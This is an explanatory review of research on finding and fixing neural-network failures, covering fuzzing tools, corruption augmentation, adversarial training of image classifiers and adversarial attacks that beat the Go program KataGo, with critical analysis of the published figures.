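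Pei and colleagues applied DeepXplore to 15 models trained on five datasets, which included photographs, driving scenes and malicious software. On an ordinary laptop, it took about a second on average to find an input that a model got wrong. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. In the best case, retraining on such inputs gave 3% higher accuracy than retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

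When models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three or more models, a developer can use the majority's answer as the label for retraining, though the majority may be wrong. DeepXplore also misses any mistake that all the models share, and models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. For example, if every network labelled a white trailer as sky, DeepXplore would not detect the error.

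### Synthetic fog and rain

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) needed only one model at a time for DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that steer a car from camera images. It checks each network against the rule that fog or rain should hardly change the steering, which testers call a metamorphic relation. The rule cannot demand identical angles, because a driver can safely steer a little differently. DeepTest therefore reports an error only if

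(angle predicted for the altered image − human driver's angle)² > λ · MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images and λ sets the tolerance.

DeepTest combined nine transformations, such as rotation, blur, fog and rain, and favoured those that had already raised neuron coverage for a given image. With its error tolerance, λ, set to 5, it reported 6,339 errors in three networks that had placed well in a public competition. Tian and colleagues checked the reports by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. The total depends heavily on λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 cuts the number of errors on images with added rain from 6,133 to 63. The total also depends on the network, since one of the three accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448 errors on images with added fog.

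They then retrained one of the networks, called Epoch. They added fog and rain to the frames of one recorded drive, trained the network on the original data and a random 66% of the altered frames, and tested it on the other 34% and their unaltered versions. The mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the unaltered frames. The networks' outputs run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so Epoch's typical error in fog fell from about 11 degrees to about 8.

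This was an early sign that generated corner cases could help without harming ordinary performance, but the experiment was a weak test. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test frames into the training set. Epoch's original training data also came from other drives, so retraining was its first exposure to this road. Afterwards its steering error was lower in synthetic rain (0.07) than on the frames without rain (0.09), which suggests that it had partly learned those rainy frames. Tian and colleagues could have checked this by retraining a second copy of Epoch on unaltered frames from the same drive.

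### One and a half million altered images

Later work on fuzzing mostly counted failures and seldom retrained models on them. Vekariya and colleagues did both, on a much larger scale than DeepTest. They used four image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small pictures of 100 kinds of objects and animals (CIFAR-100). For each collection, they combined seven coverage criteria with three rules for choosing the next seed, which made 84 fuzzing campaigns.

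They retrained each network on the corner cases found with one criterion and tested it on cases found with other criteria. The table gives averages over the criteria.

| Collection | Ordinary accuracy before retraining | Corner cases generated | Accuracy on held-out cases before | Accuracy on held-out cases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.98% | 163,327 | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| SVHN | 92.83% | 261,509 | 7.12% | 68.63% |
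| GTSRB | 99.69% | 190,984 | 1.13% | 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.00% | 923,289 | 0.39% | 85.44% |
| Total or mean | | 1,539,109 | 2.82% | 80.36% |

In the rise from 2.82% to 80.36%, the first figure is close to zero by design, because the fuzzer saves only images that the network gets wrong. A second network trained on the same original data from a different random start would make somewhat different mistakes, so it would get some of these images right without retraining. Vekariya and colleagues compare the retrained networks only with the originals, so their results don't show how much of the gain arises this way.

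The held-out images also come from the same mutators as the training images, so the gain is weak evidence that the classifier would do better on real photographs or other kinds of distortion.

The training and test sets probably share source photographs too. On CIFAR-100, the fuzzer produced about 125 altered images for each of the 7,400 seeds, and with the best selection rule nearly every seed contributed. Vekariya and colleagues describe the sets from different criteria as disjoint, but they don't say whether the source photographs differ. If the sets do share photographs, the network may have trained on a blurred picture of a wolf and been tested on a darkened copy of the same picture. After retraining, the CIFAR-100 network scored higher on altered pictures (85%) than on ordinary ones (about 77%). Shared photographs would help explain this, as would the use of only seeds that the original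 network could already classify.

The check on ordinary accuracy has a similar problem. Vekariya and colleagues took their seeds from the ordinary test set, so they retrained the networks on altered copies of the same images they then used to check for harm. They regard the test set as independent because they did not retrain on the unaltered images, but a network that has learned the label of a foggy image has an advantage on the clear version, which may account for some of the rise of about 3.5 points in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100.

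Even so, ordinary accuracy fell by 0.37 points on average. Vekariya and colleagues give different figures for the largest drop: 2.35 points in the introduction, between 2.01 and 3.1 points for traffic signs (depending on the criterion) in the results section, and less than 3 points in the conclusion.

Any of these drops in accuracy would be serious for the traffic-sign network, which originally misclassified only 0.31% of ordinary images. A drop of 2.01 points raises its error rate to 2.32%, and a drop of 3.1 points raises it to 3.41%, between seven and eleven times the original rate. Retraining also raises accuracy on altered signs by 76.81 points, but it reduces the total number of errors only if images like these make up more than about 2.5% to 4% of the network's input. They make up far less of the ordinary test set, at most about 0.3%, because the original network failed on nearly all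 such images and its total error rate was only 0.31%.

The rule for choosing seeds mattered far more. TensorFuzz, the tool that brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, picks at random from the five newest images in the queue and one other. It keeps returning to the descendants of a few seeds, and on average only 7% of the seeds contributed to a corner case. Another tool, DeepHunter, makes an image less likely to be chosen the more often the fuzzer has mutated it. DeepHunter's rule raised the share to 65%, and Vekariya and colleagues reached 78% by adding a limit of 100 mutations per original seed.

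With the TensorFuzz rule, retraining cut ordinary accuracy by 21.05 points on average and by 42.77 points on CIFAR-100, which would take a network from 74% accuracy to about 31%. The fuzzer had used about 760 of the 7,400 seeds, an average of fewer than eight for each of the 100 classes. Accuracy on held-out corner cases also rose by only about 24 points, compared with 84 under the new rule. Vekariya and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting on a narrow set of seeds. They also write that they retrained only on the generated corner cases. If they left out the original training images, nothing in the retraining data would have kept the network from forgetting what it had learned from them.

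### Whether coverage helps

Fuzzing tools use coverage on the assumption that inputs which activate new neurons are more likely to reveal new errors. Tian and colleagues offered some support by showing that neuron coverage varies with the steering angle. The correlation was statistically significant for all three networks, but it was strong only for Epoch, at 0.78. The other two networks had correlations of −0.10 and −0.11, which are too weak to guide a search. The study also compared coverage with the steering angle rather than with errors, so these correlations don't show that coverage is linked to errors.

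Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* and largely rejected it. Citing earlier experiments, Riccio and Tonella likewise report that higher neuron coverage doesn't necessarily go with finding more errors and may make the generated images less natural.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with two measures of robustness. One of them, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29, so the networks with higher coverage were if anything slightly less robust. This is evidence against treating high coverage as proof that a network is safe. It is less direct evidence against using coverage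 to guide a search for failures, since a measure unrelated to a network's overall robustness might still lead a fuzzer to varied failures.

The 84 campaigns are more directly relevant to search. Three of the seven criteria are counts based on the outputs of individual neurons. The first is neuron coverage, the second divides each neuron's usual output range into 1,500 sections and counts the sections reached, and the third counts outputs outside that range. The other four criteria measure how unusual an image is in the network's last layer. Three of these are versions of surprise adequacy, and the fourth is the distance from the average of the image's class.

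The choice of guiding measure hardly affected the results of retraining or the coverage reached, and campaigns often scored slightly lower on their own guiding measure than other campaigns did. On MNIST and GTSRB, the campaign guided by neuron coverage ended with the lowest neuron coverage of the seven campaigns, and on the other two collections it came second to last. On CIFAR-100, the campaign guided by distance from the class average reached 79.83% on the 1,500-section measure, while the campaign guided by that measure itself reached 75.83%.

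Every campaign used a coverage criterion, so the results could mean that all seven criteria help about equally or that only the mutations help. A campaign that kept correctly classified mutants at random would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone runs one, running time is the best reason for choosing a criterion. Measuring distance from the class average took about two hours per campaign, compared with nearly 19 hours for neuron coverage and more than 52 for the 1,500-section measure.

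### Altered images with the wrong label

Every number so far depends on the assumption that the altered images still show what their labels say. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked whether generated images were valid. They built one of the two automated validators that Riccio and Tonella later tested, and applied it to the output of three generators for eight digit-reading networks. It rejected 42% of the images on average, but the share depended heavily on the kind of change. On handwritten digits, it rejected more than 90% of the images that DeepXplore had partly covered with a patch, but fewer than 1% of those made with another DeepXplore transformation.

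Dola and colleagues also found that invalid images can inflate coverage. In one small network, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 69.2% of the neurons, and adding the first 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%. In 72% of all their comparisons, invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones. A fuzzer that keeps any image that increases coverage may therefore keep images that don't belong to the task.

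The 42% probably overstates how many images were unrecognisable. Riccio and Tonella applied the same validator to handwritten digits from DLFuzz, one of the three generators. It accepted only 37%, although their human assessors accepted every digit on which they agreed with each other. For DeepXplore, the validator accepted 35% and the assessors 81%. The original digits have a perfectly black background, so a little grey noise makes an image unlike the training data without making the digit hard to read. Riccio and Tonella's figure of 84% valid also comes from automated validators, so neither it nor the 42% measures what people can recognise.

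A valid image may still have the wrong label. In Riccio and Tonella's study, all the digit seeds showed a 5, but on average only 38% of the altered house numbers that people accepted as valid still showed a 5. The share was 79% for DeepXplore, which changes pixels directly, and 9% for Sinvad, which alters images through a generative model. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house-number images valid, but most showed some other digit. On handwritten digits, DeepXplore kept the label in 92% of cases and Sinvad in 58%.

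In retraining, a wrong label does far more damage than its share of the data suggests, because one mislabelled image can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. With the usual loss function, the strength of the push on each output score is the difference between the network's probability for that answer and the label's target probability. Suppose a 5 has been altered until it plainly shows a 6 but is still labelled "5", and the network gives 98% to "6" and 1% to "5". The target for "5" is 100%, so training pushes the score for "5" up with a strength of 0.99 and the score for "6" down with a strength of 0.98. If the image were correctly labelled "6", the push on the score for "6" would be only 0.02.

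Searching for failures also raises the proportion of images with wrong labels. Suppose mutation changes the true answer in 2% of images, the network's prediction differs from the old label on 95% of these, and the network misclassifies 5% of the images whose label is still right. Out of 10,000 mutants, the fuzzer saves 190 with a wrong label and 490 real errors, so 28% of the saved images are mislabelled. If a better network misclassifies only 1% of the correctly labelled images, the real errors fall to 98 and 66% of the saved images are mislabelled. In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found a similar effect for validity, with failures generated for a good classifier more likely to be invalid than those generated for a poor one.

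Held-out corner cases from the same fuzzer contain the same kind of wrong labels, so testing on them may not reveal the damage. A network that has learned to classify certain 6s as 5s scores better on these cases than one that classifies the digits correctly. Vekariya and colleagues provide a validity report with their released data, but they don't state in the paper what share of the 1.5 million images kept the right label.

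Dola and colleagues reduced the number of invalid images by adding the validator's score to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, which keeps the search close to the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits from the same seeds, and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. The change does not catch wrong labels, because a 5 that has turned into a perfect 6 still passes the validator. People still have to check the labels, but they can check a sample. If 28% of the saved images have the wrong label, a person who checks 200 chosen at random can estimate that share to within about six percentage points, which is enough to decide whether the set is fit for retraining.

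## Training on distorted and adversarially perturbed images

Vekariya and colleagues tested their retrained networks on images from the same mutators as the training images, so they did not test whether learning to handle one kind of generated corner case helps with others. If it does, developers gain some protection against kinds they have not thought of. Researchers have studied this mainly with visible distortions, such as noise and blur, and with adversarial examples.

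### Networks and people on distorted photographs

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network on each of several distortions, including blur, low contrast, rotation and two kinds of noise, then tested every network on all of them. The networks all had the same 50-layer design and sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. People did the same task in a laboratory, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds.

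The networks consistently beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion they had trained on. The training sometimes helped slightly on other distortions and sometimes did harm. The clearest failure involved uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either scored close to chance on the other.

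Training on many distortions at once didn't solve the problem of generalizing to unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on everything except one kind of noise. Both did well on all the conditions in their training data but scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained directly on it. A plausible reason is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves some pixels untouched, so a network can learn to ignore the black and white specks and use the rest of the image, whereas uniform noise alters every pixel.

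People had also never seen many of these artificial distortions, yet they handled nearly all of them better than networks trained on ordinary photographs did, so good transfer to unfamiliar distortions is possible in principle.

### Similar and dissimilar corruptions

Some kinds of training do transfer to distortions the model was not trained on. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) studied ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 distortions, or corruptions, to ImageNet photographs at five severities. Researchers who test on it normally keep those exact corruptions out of their training data, but several methods of augmentation (adding transformed copies of the training images) had still greatly improved scores.

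Mintun and colleagues suspected that the augmentations resembled the corruptions. In one experiment, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better on motion blur, although their training data contained none. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than usual. The difference makes sense because the program overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid copies of a shifted picture look like blur.

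To measure resemblance, they passed images through a network before and after a transformation t and averaged the change in its last hidden layer:

f(t) = average over images x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)],

where g(x) is the list of outputs from that layer. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − f̄‖,

where f̄ is the average of f over random versions of the corruption. They trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6, so closer training images generally meant fewer errors.

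The formula takes the minimum because a network needs only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (bright or dark specks), errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. Adding dissimilar augmentations did little harm. Both findings support training on a broad mixture rather than heavily on one distortion.

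They then tested 30 new corruptions and built a second benchmark from the ten furthest from ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network trained with only standard augmentation made about as many errors on the new benchmark as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates for that network and four augmentation methods.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on dissimilar corruptions |
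|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, kept only an eighth of its improvement. AugMix, which blends several simple transformations, kept about 60%. Robust networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions weren't simply harder. Transfer also varied by corruption. DeepAugment with AugMix cut errors by 31 points on one kind of noise but by only about 2 points on a corruption called inverse sparkles.

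Similarity between distortions doesn't reliably predict whether robustness to one will carry over to another. The two kinds of noise in the 2018 experiments look alike to people, but training on one didn't help with the other. Conversely, every method in the table greatly reduced errors on a new kind of noise that the distance measure placed far from ImageNet-C. Developers therefore have to test for transfer, and Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate test set of dissimilar transformations. In a fuzzing study, that would mean, for example, leaving fog out of retraining and using it only for testing.

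*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to image corruptions and reports that it brings consistent improvements. But augmentation that improves results on a familiar benchmark may help much less on unfamiliar corruptions.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

A program that adds noise or blur makes the same kinds of change whatever the network has learned. In adversarial training, the program searches at every step for the small change that does most harm to the current network. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes this as one optimisation inside another:

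min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

Here θ denotes the network's weights, x is an image with label y, L is the loss, δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of permitted changes. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, pixel values run from 0 to 1 and none may change by more than ε = 8/255 (an ℓ∞ limit). The inner maximisation finds the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

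Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent. The program starts from a small random change, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves every value by a fixed step α in the harmful direction:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

The clip operation resets any change beyond the limit to the limit. A common setting is ten steps with α = 2/255. After these steps, the program updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the attacked images, then uses the new weights to attack the next batch.

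Suppose a linear classifier uses two measurements of an image, x₁ and x₂, to calculate the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 4. It labels the image "ship" if s is positive and "truck" if s is negative, and the probability it gives to "ship" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For an image of a ship with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.2, the score is 1.8, so the classifier correctly labels the image "ship", with a probability of 86%.

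If the attack can change each measurement by up to 0.4, the worst change lowers both by the full amount, to 0.6 and −0.2, because both weights are positive. The score becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the classifier wrongly outputs "truck". For a linear classifier, one step finds the worst change exactly.

The outer update uses the attacked measurements. The classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 45%, so the strength of the correction is 0.55. With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are

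w₁ = 1 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.33
w₂ = 4 + 0.55 × (−0.2) = 3.89.

After the same attack, the score is now 0.02, so the answer is barely correct. An ordinary update on the unattacked image would have raised both weights, to 1.14 and 4.03. The attacked image would then have scored −0.12, and the answer would still have been wrong. Adversarial training lowers w₂ because the attack can make x₂ misleading by reversing its sign.

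### The price in computation and ordinary accuracy

The same example shows how adversarial training can make a classifier worse on ordinary images. Suppose x₂ always has the correct sign, positive for ships and negative for trucks, but a size of only 0.2, while x₁ has a size of 1 but the correct sign in only 90% of images. A classifier that uses only x₂ gets every ordinary image right and every attacked image wrong. One that uses only x₁ gets 90% of both ordinary and attacked images right. Combining the measurements doesn't help, because any weights that classify every ordinary image correctly misclassify every attacked one.

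Real networks can draw on far more evidence, but adversarial training also lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. An adversarially trained network from 2020 classified 85.29% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while an ordinary classifier that the same research group used in 2021 scored 95.68%. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under attack, was 57.14%, while an ordinary network's is close to zero. Of these two networks, the adversarially trained one makes fewer total errors only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. Developers can adjust the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy with a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss to a penalty for giving different outputs on the original and attacked images.

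Adversarial training also takes much more computation, since each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training iteration by nine.

Training on visible corruptions doesn't usually carry this penalty in accuracy. Mintun and colleagues note that it often slightly improves accuracy on ordinary images.

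### Why generated images help

An adversarially trained classifier must correctly classify every permitted variation of an image as well as the image itself, which is harder to learn than ordinary classification from the same number of examples. With too few examples, the network overfits, and its loss on attacked training images keeps falling while its accuracy on attacked test images gets worse.

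Adding photographs from a much larger collection raised the 2020 design's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. But the maintainers withdrew the collection because it contained offensive images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) looked for a replacement that needed no new photographs.

They trained a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The diffusion model generated a million new images, and the classifier labelled them. They then trained a robust network on both sets, using the objective

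α × (average attacked loss on original images) + (1 − α) × (average attacked loss on generated images),

where α, here, is the weight given to the original images. For one network design, robust accuracy rose from 54.44% to 60.73%.

This works even though the diffusion model was trained only on images that the robust network already had. Gowal and colleagues attribute the gain to new images that resemble real ones without duplicating them. They looked for each image's closest match among samples from the training set, the test set and the other generated images. For the diffusion model, 29% of the closest matches were in the training set, 29% were in the test set and 42% were among the other generated images. For mixup, which averages pairs of images, 90% were in the training set. Common augmentations like mixup had added little to adversarial training.

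Generated images can help without looking realistic. Gowal and colleagues also generated images at random from the average and variation of the pixels in each class. These were extremely blurry, but adding them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. The labels can be imperfect too. When a classifier with 74.47% accuracy labelled the generated images, their largest network reached 59.83% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% without generated images. These results came from a single round of generation, but repeated training on generated data can make models worse.

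Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) made further gains in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by switching to a newer diffusion model while keeping the training method almost unchanged. People couldn't tell the two models' pictures apart, but the newer model's pictures matched real ones more closely by a standard statistical measure. That measure doesn't fully predict robustness, since Gowal and colleagues got less robust networks from a generator that scored slightly better than their diffusion model.

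*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal activations. It adds a loss term that trains the classifier to represent an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original. The table compares the main CIFAR-10 results, all with the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

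| Result | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 network | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The first three rows use the same network design, but the 2020 network trained for 200 passes through the data and the next two for the equivalent of 2,000. Some of the gain may come from this longer training rather than from the generated images. The last two rows also use different designs. Even so, both kinds of accuracy have risen together. Much of the original loss in ordinary accuracy therefore came from a shortage of data.

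With the 2026 network, the share of inputs that must be attacks for adversarial training to improve overall accuracy falls from about 15% to under 1%, again compared with the ordinary classifier that scored 95.68%. The share is about 6% when the comparison is with the best ordinary classifiers, which now score close to 100% on CIFAR-10.

Harder datasets leave much more room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues report best accuracies of 69.95% on ordinary images and 37.43% under attack. On ImageNet, their most accurate network scored 76.86% on ordinary images and 55.53% under attack, but the attack could change each pixel only half as much as on CIFAR-100.

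### Attack images that people also misread

To find out how far more data and larger networks could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on generated datasets of different sizes and quality. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. It depends on the quality of the generated images, and even with perfect ones the fit implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

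Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. Their best network used a little over 10^21, so the prediction extrapolates nearly a billionfold beyond the data. The exact figure is therefore very uncertain, but the formula suggests that scaling alone would be impractical.

Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that the team's best network had got wrong under attack. By the team's criteria, 727 of these images were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, the picture seemed to show something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

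Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. These figures are rough because there were only three human judges, all from the research team.

Adversarial training, like fuzzing, may therefore teach a network wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images. The problem may grow as networks become more robust, because earlier research they cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

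### Attacks not used in training

Adversarial training gives partial protection against some attacks outside its training set. Besides the ℓ∞ limit on the change to each pixel value, researchers often use an ℓ2 limit, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Attacks under each limit can produce images that attacks under the other cannot. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values (three per pixel), an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows an attack to change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. But changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 total of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

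Huang and colleagues took networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and tested them against ℓ2 attacks. The largest network from Wang and colleagues scored 69.78%, about 15 points below the 84.86% scored by a network of the same design trained against ℓ2 attacks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks still gave far more protection than ordinary training, which gives almost none.

Greater robustness to the attack used in training doesn't guarantee greater robustness to other attacks. Wang and colleagues' smaller network, trained with 20 million generated images, scored 67.31% against ℓ∞ attacks and 70.25% against ℓ2 attacks. Their larger network, trained with 50 million, scored more than three points higher against ℓ∞ attacks but half a point lower against ℓ2 attacks.

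Slightly rotating or shifting an image can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, particularly along edges, although a person would hardly notice. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that even state-of-the-art models remain vulnerable to such changes. Gowal and colleagues report that training with augmentation methods such as DeepAugment, which help with visible corruptions, doesn't improve robustness to targeted attacks that change each pixel by no more than a small, fixed amount.

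Training on one kind of distortion therefore protects mostly against others that affect the network in a similar way, and training on a broad mixture protects against more kinds. A developer who wants robustness to noise, rotation and small targeted changes should train on all three, then test on a kind of distortion left out of training. None of these experiments tested whether such training also helps a network recognise unfamiliar objects or unusual arrangements of familiar ones. A network trained this way may still fail to recognise an overturned lorry in a clear photograph.

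## Repeated failure search and retraining: a Go program and a text classifier

Adversarial training on images repeats the search for failures at every step, but only within a small, fixed range of changes to each image. Two research groups searched without that limit, retrained their models on what they found, and searched again to see whether the failures would run out.

### How a superhuman Go program loses to a weak player

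In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search uses these estimates to look ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before a move, and KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits.

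The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it trained on positions that arise between two copies of itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second network trained only to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but had no access to its weights. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo but lost to human amateurs.

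The website *Adversarial policies in Go* shows how the attacker wins. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, as an amateur would. But its network rates the ring as safe and still predicts a win many moves after the loss has become unavoidable. More search helps only slowly, because the search relies on the same mistaken estimates. Even at ten million visits per move, KataGo lost 72% of games. According to *Human games*, a Go expert used the same trick to beat a top bot on the server KGS in 14 of 15 games.

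Rings of this kind are corner cases because they are rare and because KataGo makes errors on them. KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the problem. The rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network has little data on them, and what it learns from other large groups doesn't carry over well enough.

### Why Go should be easy to fix

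Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. They chose Go because the conditions favour the defender. The rules never change, an attacker can make only legal moves, and KataGo already plays far better than people. They also see no basic conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit, whereas adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. A developer can generate as many games as computing power allows, and nobody has to label them because the rules determine who won.

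This makes Go a demanding test of retraining, because a developer can't blame failure on scarce data or changing conditions. But the test is harsher than most uses in one respect, because the attacker adapts to the retrained network, unlike road hazards such as fog and overturned lorries.

### Training on hand-made positions

Wu had already begun the first defence in December 2022, when he set 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from hand-written ring positions. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. The retrained network stopped losing to the original attacker.

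Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against KataGo's December 2023 network. One won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. Another won 91% at 512 visits with an unrelated trick they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as though it could then take one back. But recapturing would recreate an earlier board position, which Go's superko rule forbids. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

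Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. The rule almost never matters, and the same shape occurs fairly often in normal games where giving up the stones is harmless. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from the harmless cases. He also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions, so retraining on rings probably didn't create this weakness.

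In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attackers to the training data. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the May network. This attacker made a bigger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

The table shows how the main attackers did against each defence. The last column compares the computation used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train the network it attacked.

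| Network | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, June 2022 | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Bigger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
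| Nine rounds of retraining | Separate attacker 1 | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separate attacker 2 | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | Adapted ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-made positions were only a tiny part of KataGo's training, so a larger share might have worked better. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues returned to the undefended network of June 2022 and trained it in nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved network and began the next round.

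Within each round, the network with 256 visits soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and the final network beat all eight attackers from the earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker, which no network had trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers outside the nine rounds. One started from an early version of the original attacker that didn't yet use rings, but it discovered them anyway. It leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture while KataGo builds a long, loosely connected ring. KataGo could then capture some of those stones, but instead it fills the last empty point next to its own ring and loses the whole ring on the next move. The other attacker passes for its first few moves and then builds another kind of ring. Both usually won at 512 visits and almost always lost at 4,096, so the nine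 rounds gave some protection when KataGo searched more.

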